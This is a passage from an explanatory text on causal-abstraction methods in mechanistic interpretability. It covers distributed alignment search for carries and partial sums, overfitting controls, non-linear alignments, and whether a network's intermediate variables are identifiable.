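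This check would detect the activation of neuron 3 but might miss a parasite feature. Sutter and colleagues point out that the steering direction can be active on ordinary inputs. A swap may therefore produce a state that the network sometimes reaches on other inputs.

### An unsuccessful search for the carry

A swap can fail even when the search has many directions to choose from. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, looked for carries in Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, whose developers published versions from several stages of its training. He tested the version produced by training on example answers and the finished model, which had also gone through reinforcement learning.

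Probes at the end of the prompt predicted whether a column would receive a carry. Their accuracy averaged 71 percent at the earlier stage and 74 percent in the finished model, compared with 57 percent for always guessing the more common case. Moving activations along the probe's direction had no more effect than moving them along random directions, so this direction did not control the carry.

Dalton then used a version of DAS that also learns the size of the subspace. He chose pairs of four-digit additions in which swapping the carry should change exactly one digit of the answer. He trained on 1,024 pairs, chose the best settings using another 256, and ran the final test on 64 new pairs.

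| Result | Earlier stage | Finished model |
|---|---|---|
| Dimensions used, out of 4,096 | 2,137 | 2,102 |
| Predicted answer on the pairs used to choose settings | 3.1% | 9.4% |
| Predicted answer on new pairs | 1.6% | 12.5% |
| All other digits unchanged on new pairs | 62.5% | 90.3% |

On new pairs, the swaps succeeded one and eight times out of 64, with the eight successes coming from the finished model. A swap that did nothing would score zero, because the predicted answer always differs from the original one. The swap in the finished model therefore had some effect, but it did not reliably control a carry, even though the subspace took up about half of the layer. At layer 27, replacing the full activations of the eight tokens before the relevant column never produced the predicted answer.

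Dalton leaves open the possibility that the model has a carry. It may be spread over several tokens or layers, or represented nonlinearly, or the search may have covered the wrong locations. The causal model could also be wrong. A network that adds on circles of different periods, as Feucht and colleagues found in Llama-3.1-8B, would not necessarily need a separate carry.

### Controls for the addition scores

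Pîslar and colleagues tested the alignments in the carry experiment on new pairs of problems. They trained DAS on a quarter of all possible pairs, so almost every one of the 1,000 inputs must have appeared in training many times. Testing on the remaining pairs would therefore not show whether an alignment works for new inputs.

DAS had a lot of freedom in its search, because a 256-dimensional subspace in a layer of 4,608 numbers has over a million adjustable values. If the activations for the 1,000 inputs are linearly independent, which is possible in a layer this large, some direction will match any assignment of numbers to inputs, even a random one. DAS could then find a separating direction for any candidate quantity, whether or not the network had computed it.

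A better test would train DAS on pairs from 800 inputs and score it on pairs from the other 200, which still leaves 39,800 ordered pairs for scoring. A layer that holds only X+Y and Z can score at most about 13 percent for Y+Z and X+Z. If those two scores fell to about that level while the scores for X+Y and Z stayed well above it, overfitting would explain much of the apparent mixture. If all the scores stayed the same, overfitting would not be the explanation.

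Using smaller subspaces would also constrain the search. The smallest that Pîslar and colleagues tried have 64 dimensions and almost 300,000 adjustable values. Feucht and colleagues needed only 8 or 16 dimensions for sums in a much larger model, so 1 to 16 would be a reasonable range to try here. A good score in a small subspace would be less likely to result from overfitting, but it could still come from an inactive pathway, since even a one-dimensional subspace can contain one, as the direction between neurons 2 and 3 shows.

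Researchers could also run DAS on a copy of GPT-2 small with random weights, as Geiger and colleagues did with their small networks. Any score above chance would then come from the search and the architecture, not from learned addition. A closer comparison would keep the trained network but give each input an arbitrary number in place of X+Y, and train DAS to shift the answer by the difference between the source's number and the base's. If this arbitrary number scored nearly as well as Y+Z on the inputs used to train DAS, the score for Y+Z would be no evidence that the network adds Y and Z first.

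## Whether a network has one correct set of intermediate variables

Suppose X+Y and Y+Z both kept high scores at layer 7 after all of these controls. GPT-2 small might add X and Y first on some inputs and Y and Z first on others, in which case a better description would include both sums. Or it might use a single method on every input, and the swaps might be unable to show which causal model describes it. More swaps of the same kind would then never settle the question.

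Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if unlimited data would leave only one possible value for it. For example, if a researcher can observe only the sum of a and b, no number of observations will reveal a. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) applies the term to explanations of neural networks, calling an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that meets a fixed standard of validity.

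### The argument against a unique explanation

The case against uniqueness rests on four premises, and each is open to an objection.

1. The rival explanations answer the same question. Two accounts of a network can both be right if one is more detailed than the other, or if they concern different behaviors. Some philosophers of science think most competing explanations differ in this harmless way. Méloux and colleagues avoid the objection by comparing only explanations of the same behavior at the same level of detail.
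2. An explanation is valid if it passes the field's tests, such as an IIA of 1. The objection is that passing may be necessary without being sufficient, so better tests could eliminate some of the rivals.
3. More than one explanation passes. The evidence for this comes mostly from tiny networks or from very flexible alignments, and may not carry over to ordinary tests on large networks.
4. The explanations that pass contradict each other. But some may be rewordings of one explanation, and others may be true together, for instance if the network keeps two copies of a variable.

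Even if all four premises hold, they show only that the tests don't identify a single explanation. The network may still compute its answer in one definite way.

### Counting every explanation of a small network

Méloux and colleagues checked the third premise on networks small enough for an exhaustive search. A typical one had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output. They trained it to compute XOR, which is true if exactly one of the inputs, A and B, is true. They then looked for explanations in two ways.

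- Circuit first: they listed the parts of the network that compute XOR without the rest. For each part, they looked for ways to label every neuron with a logic gate that matches its activations on ordinary inputs.
- Algorithm first: they listed formulas for XOR, tried assigning each formula's intermediate gates to every possible set of neurons, and kept the assignments with an IIA of 1.

In one network, the circuit-first search found 85 working circuits with 45,543 labelings in total. The algorithm-first search found 159 perfect assignments for just two candidate formulas. In a larger set of networks, a test of all 56 XOR formulas up to a certain length found that an average of 2.7 passed per network, with about ten assignments between them.

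As the hidden layers widened from two to five neurons, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. Fewer than 2 percent of the networks had exactly one perfect assignment, and none had exactly one labeled circuit.

The circuit-first counts are larger, but they have little bearing on partial sums in GPT-2 small because the circuit-first search involves no swaps. The 24 labelings that Méloux and colleagues list for one circuit show why the counts are so large. One neuron in effect counts how many inputs are on. Its activation is above 0.321 if neither is on, between −0.003 and 0.321 if one is, and below −0.003 if both are. A logic gate has only two values, so the researcher has to split this range in two. Splitting it at 0.321 makes the neuron "neither is on", and splitting it at −0.003 makes it "not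 both are on". A variable with three values would describe the neuron without forcing this choice.

Two other labelings of the same circuit differ only in the final gate. The two gates give different outputs only when both neurons that feed them are off, which no ordinary input causes. A swap could cause it, so the test that Méloux and colleagues left out of this search might have eliminated one of the labelings.

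The algorithm-first search did use swaps, so its results are more relevant. In the one network for which the paper lists every result, four formulas passed, with 12 assignments between them. The count was meant to exclude trivial variations such as negated gates, yet two of the formulas are

$$\neg(A \wedge B) \wedge (A \vee B) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \neg\big((A \wedge B) \vee \neg(A \vee B)\big)$$

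Both compute XOR as "at least one, but not both", and their assignments use the same neurons with true and false swapped. The other two formulas are also negated versions of each other. They compute XOR and then unnecessarily check that at least one input is on.

All 12 assignments use the same neuron for "both are on". They differ in how they use the other two neurons in that layer, which both seem to represent "at least one is on", and in whether they include the unnecessary step. All 12 therefore describe the same basic algorithm. For this network, the fourth premise looks weak, and the average of 2.7 formulas probably counts some algorithms twice. Other networks, particularly the larger ones, could still have candidate algorithms that really differ.

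Spare capacity seems to account for some of the variety. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks of a fixed size to compute several logic gates at once, the number of explanations per network fell as they added gates, up to about four. They also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone. So a larger network and more realistic data don't remove the problem for circuits, though this experiment again used no swaps.

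### Alignments that do the computing

A second argument for the third premise applies to networks of any size. DAS only rotates a layer's activations, but the formal definition of causal abstraction allows any reversible function as an alignment. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that, under five assumptions, any causal model fits any network perfectly if all such functions are allowed.

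1. It is possible to list the inputs one by one, as with all finite pieces of text.
2. No layer loses information, so two different inputs never produce the same activations.
3. At every layer, each possible output has some activations that would lead to it.
4. The network has enough neurons, in the right order of layers, to give each variable a place and leave at least one neuron over in each layer.
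5. The network solves the task.

The addition task shows how the proof works. Suppose a layer of GPT-2 small gives each of the 1,000 inputs its own pattern of activations. A sufficiently flexible alignment can map each pattern to the value of Y+Z for that input, store the value in one coordinate, and use the other coordinates to identify the input. With (4, 2, 8) as the base and (3, 9, 7) as the source, the causal model for Y+Z predicts 4 + 16 = 20. After the swap, the alignment can map the mixed coordinates back to activations that make the network output 20. The alignment has then done the computation that the causal model attributes to the network. The same construction works for X+Y, X+Z or any other variable.

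The second assumption requires only that some trace of the difference between inputs remains, however faint, so it can still hold after a layer has replaced X and Y with their sum. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random weights almost certainly satisfy it if their arithmetic has unlimited precision.

Sutter and colleagues also tested whether training can find these alignments, since a proof that they exist does not guarantee that it will. They trained alignments made from reversible neural networks and tested them on new examples. On the earlier task of deciding whether two pairs of objects both match or both differ, these alignments reached an IIA above 80 percent in networks with random weights, compared with about 50 percent for guessing. In trained networks, rotations scored much lower at the third layer than at the first, but alignments made from reversible networks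 did not show this difference.

The exception was the variable in a causal model that copies the first object unchanged, where the IIA stayed near 50 percent. With only 1,000 training examples, the alignment fitted those examples over 99 percent of the time, but with 1.28 million it could not exceed 55 percent even on the training set. The theorem's perfect alignment may exist here too, but the alignment network was probably too small to express it.

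Sutter and colleagues also used the name task, with a causal model whose only variable was the order of the names. In Pythia models with random weights, the flexible alignments scored 100 percent on new sentences. They also scored well on two small trained models that could not do the task at all, even though the theorem assumes that the network solves it.

When the test sentences contained names that had not appeared in training, the alignment failed for the random 410-million-parameter model. It remained perfect for the trained model, where a rotation also scored fairly well. So the random model's apparent success seems to have depended on familiar names. An equivalent check for addition would be to hold out every input that contains a 7.

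### Two formulas with the same answers

The clearest demonstration of what flexible alignments hide comes from a task based on the distributive law. Let A, B and C each stand for whether two objects in a pair match. The network has to compute

$$(A \wedge B) \vee (B \wedge C) = B \wedge (A \vee C)$$

The expressions "(A and B) or (B and C)" and "B and (A or C)" always have the same value, but they suggest different steps. The first has the intermediate variables "A and B" and "B and C", while the second has "B" and "A or C".

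Sutter and colleagues trained networks to solve the task using the steps of one chosen formula. During training, they swapped groups of neurons in the second layer and rewarded the network for giving the output that the chosen formula predicts. The two variables had 12 neurons each and together filled the layer. The researchers then tested both formulas on each network.

| Formula used in training | IIA for that formula, rotation | IIA for the other formula, rotation | Both formulas, flexible alignment |
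|---|---|---|---|
| Left side | about 1.00 | about 0.75 | nearly perfect |
| Right side | about 1.00 | about 0.65 | perfect |

The test distinguishes the right formula from the others when alignments are limited to rotations, but not when more flexible alignments are allowed. This failure is entirely due to the test, since the researchers knew which steps they had trained into the network.

The middle column also matters for interpreting partial scores. The wrong formula scored 0.65 to 0.75 in networks trained to follow a single algorithm on every input. A swap that did nothing would have scored around 0.5, so these scores reflect a real effect, but nothing in training encouraged the networks to mix two algorithms. The partial scores in GPT-2 small could arise in the same way, although chance levels are much lower for addition.

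### What justifies a linear alignment

Restricting the alignment to a rotation makes it possible again to choose between candidate sets of variables, because a rotation can't compute "A or C" from A and C. It can only select directions in which the network's activations already vary. If swapping activations along those directions works, the network must have done more of the computation itself than it would need to with a flexible alignment.

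Restricting the alignment helps less with addition, because a rotation can pick out the sum of two numbers even if the layer has not added them. All seven causal models therefore still pass in that case. The restriction narrows the choice of descriptions, but not always to one.

The restriction also needs a justification, which is usually the linear representation hypothesis that networks encode information in linear subspaces. The architecture gives this hypothesis some support. Attention and feed-forward networks both begin by multiplying their input by a matrix of weights, so later layers can easily pick out a quantity that lies along a direction. But feed-forward networks can also process information that isn't encoded linearly, so the architecture doesn't guarantee the hypothesis.

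In Sutter and colleagues' experiments, Pythia-410M began to solve the name task after about 3,000 training steps. The most flexible alignment scored almost perfectly from the start, when the model could not yet do the task, while the score for rotations rose roughly in line with the model's performance. This makes rotations look like the better measure of what the model has learned. Sutter and colleagues share that intuition but say they cannot justify it formally. Rotations also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that even rotations can add something to the computation.

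Rotations can work even when a quantity is represented on a circle, as numbers are in Llama-3.1-8B, because a swap can replace both of the circle's dimensions together. Rotations fail only when no subspace separates the quantity from everything else.

Sutter and colleagues advise using linear alignments if there is independent reason to think the quantity has a linear representation. Otherwise, a researcher has to trade the accuracy of an alignment against its complexity, and there is no principle for deciding how much complexity to allow. Earlier researchers faced the same problem with probes, which can also succeed by computing a quantity themselves rather than reading it from the network, and never fully solved it.

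### A causal model that passes only on some inputs

Even a simple alignment can support a false description if the inputs vary too little. Consider a system with two inputs, A and B, each 0 or 1. It copies A to a middle node and from there to the output. It also copies B to another node, which affects nothing else. Suppose a researcher tests the system only on (0, 0) and (1, 1).

The researcher proposes a causal model in which an input determines a middle variable, which determines the output. The researcher aligns the middle variable and output correctly but aligns the input with B instead of A. The causal model predicts the right output on both test inputs. If the researcher sets the middle node to 1 while the inputs are (0, 0), the causal model and the system both output 1. Every such test passes, even though B has no effect on the output. The mistake appears only on an input such as (1,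 0), where the causal model predicts 0 and the system outputs 1.

Restricting the causal model to inputs where A and B are equal makes its predictions correct. However, the model still implies that B is responsible for the output, which is false even on (1, 1). Changing B alone would show this, but it would also create an input outside the permitted set.

Testing on more inputs does not fully solve the problem either, because a system could behave as predicted on every input in a finite test set and differently on the next one. Some assumption about how the system treats untested inputs is always necessary, and it needs to be more plausible when the tested set is small.

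This matters for the groups in combined models. A causal model that passes every swap in a group also passes every swap in any smaller part of that group, while others may start to pass as the group shrinks. For addition, the overlap is easy to work out. Swapping X+Y should give $X_s + Y_s + Z_b$, and swapping Y+Z should give $X_b + Y_s + Z_s$. These are equal whenever

$$X_s - Z_s = X_b - Z_b$$

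This happens for only 6.7 percent of all input pairs, but for every pair in a group where X always equals Z.

| Group of inputs | Size | Causal models with identical predictions | Different predictions left |
|---|---|---|---|
| All inputs | 1,000 | none | 7 |
| X = Z | 100 | X+Y with Y+Z, and X with Z | 5 |
| X = Z = 5 | 10 | all that include Y, and all that don't | 2 |
| Only (5, 2, 5) | 1 | all seven | 1 |

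If GPT-2 small always added X and Y first, a researcher who fitted Y+Z to the 100 inputs with X = Z could still find a perfect alignment. It would actually be the alignment for X+Y, because the two sums are equal on those inputs. If researchers could use any number of groups, they could put each input in its own group, and every causal model would pass.

This overlap is much less of a problem in larger groups. In the 280 inputs where X and Z differ by at most 1, the predictions for X+Y and Y+Z agree on only a third of pairs. The overlap therefore can't be the main reason a group of several hundred inputs has an IIA of 0.9 or more, but it might be for a group of a few dozen. When a combined model uses small groups, researchers should check how often the rival causal models make different predictions within each group.

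### Stricter tests

If only one explanation should pass, the test needs to be stricter. Méloux and colleagues doubt that adding a preference for simplicity would be enough. Preferring the smallest circuit would mean rejecting a completely different explanation because it has one more neuron, and in their experiments several explanations were equally simple. They suggest requiring an explanation to account for all of the network's states and to give a causal reason for leaving any component out. They also recommend combining several independent criteria.

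By this standard, none of X+Y, Y+Z and their combined model would completely describe a layer with several partly accurate variables. Each leaves some swaps unexplained, and the combined model makes no prediction for some swaps between groups. An acceptable causal model would have to predict the failed swaps as well as the successful ones, including the wrong answer the network gives after each failure.

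Too many explanations pass the current tests, but stricter tests could rule out every causal model simple enough to understand. That result would still show that the simple descriptions were approximations.

### Comparing networks without naming their variables

Another approach is to ask whether two networks work the same way without first describing how either works. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) treats two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

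Their method makes variants of each network by changing components that don't matter for the task, which should leave its interpretation intact. It then checks whether each network's activations are closer to those of its own variant or to those of the other network. Closeness here means how well a linear map can convert one set of activations into the other. If $s$ is the number of times that a network is closer to its own variant, over $n$ rounds of two comparisons, the score is

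$$\text{congruity} = 1 - \left|\frac{s}{n} - 1\right|$$

If the networks work in the same way, each comparison should be like a coin toss, so $s$ is close to $n$ and the score is close to 1. If they work differently, each network is always closer to its own variant, so $s$ is $2n$ and the score is 0.

Sun and Toneva tested this on networks with known algorithms for deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the algorithms sorted the list and two counted duplicates, and 100 different networks implemented each algorithm. The average score was 0.43 among the sorting algorithms but 0.01 between sorting and counting. On the name task, scores averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family, and 0.13 between the two. This agrees with earlier studies, which had found different circuits in the two families.

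For the addition network, one could build a transformer that always adds X and Y first and another that always adds Y and Z first, then compare GPT-2 small with both, either overall or separately on the groups from a combined model. If GPT-2 small resembled the first transformer on one group and the second on the other, this would be good evidence that its representation depends on the input, and that evidence would not rely on alignments found by DAS.

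An intermediate score on every input would be as ambiguous as a partial IIA. The method also doesn't fully avoid the problem of uniqueness, because a researcher has to know which components are unimportant to make variants, and this can differ depending on which circuit the researcher uses.

### Discovering the variables from the network

Researchers usually test variables they thought of in advance, so they can't find a correct description that nobody proposed. In *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026) instead try to learn the variables from measurements of the network.

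They start with a table $A$ that records which neurons directly affect which others. They assume that all these effects pass through a small number of hidden factors. The table then splits into two smaller ones,

$$A = Q \diamond R^{\top}$$

where $Q$ records which neurons feed each factor, $R$ records which neurons each factor affects, and $\diamond$ means that one neuron affects another if at least one factor connects them. For example, if ten neurons feed a factor that affects ten others, one factor replaces 100 separate connections.

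A table can generally be split into factors in several ways. Saulus and colleagues prove that only one split is possible, apart from the order of the factors, if every factor has two anchor neurons, one that feeds only that factor and one that only that factor affects. A factor's connections can be read directly from those of its anchors. The other neurons may belong to several factors, so the method allows distributed representation.

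Knowing the connections does not determine the factors' values. Without further assumptions, a factor could represent X+Y, its square or any other reversible recoding. If the factors are weighted sums of neurons, the recoding can only rescale a factor and add a constant, so X+Y and 2(X+Y) + 3 would count as the same variable.

In simulations where the factors should be recoverable up to such a change, the learned factors had an average correlation of 0.83 with the true ones. This fell to 0.63 when the relations in both directions were nonlinear. Results varied considerably between simulations, even though the researchers had built in the anchors the proof requires. Nobody knows in advance whether a trained network has such anchors.

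People also rely on their own hypotheses when they interpret the factors. Saulus and colleagues studied networks that decide whether a number is divisible by 6 and compared the learned factors with concepts chosen beforehand, such as divisibility by 2 and by 3. A factor that matched none of these concepts might be correct but uninterpretable.

If the method worked on GPT-2 small, a layer that held X+Y and Z separately should yield two factors. A layer that held X+Y on some inputs and Y+Z on others would be harder to describe, because the method learns one set of connections for all inputs. It might find a factor for each sum, with complicated rules for when each matters, or it might find a factor that resembles neither. In the latter case, X+Y and Y+Z, which are each accurate on only some inputs, could be imperfect human guesses at a single variable that fits every input.

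### Explanations that serve a purpose

The last reply is that several explanations can be good at once, because on a pragmatic view an explanation is good if it helps someone predict or control the network. Méloux and colleagues point out that the dispute over the subspace illusion was partly about this standard, since a swap that works through an unused pathway can still be useful for control. They also mention the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe different quantities but make identical predictions.

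On this view, partial accuracy is not a defect in itself. If swapping X+Y gives the intended answer on 98 percent of pairs in a known group of inputs, a researcher can use the swap to control the network on those inputs. A combined model is then a guide to which intervention to use on which inputs, whether or not it reveals what the layer normally represents.

The comparison with mechanics is limited, because the two formulations of mechanics agree on every experiment, whereas X+Y and Y+Z predict different outputs for more than 93 percent of swaps. The mechanism can also matter for some purposes. Predicting how a network will behave on inputs outside the tested set requires a description that remains correct there, and two descriptions that were equally useful within a small group of inputs may give different predictions outside it.
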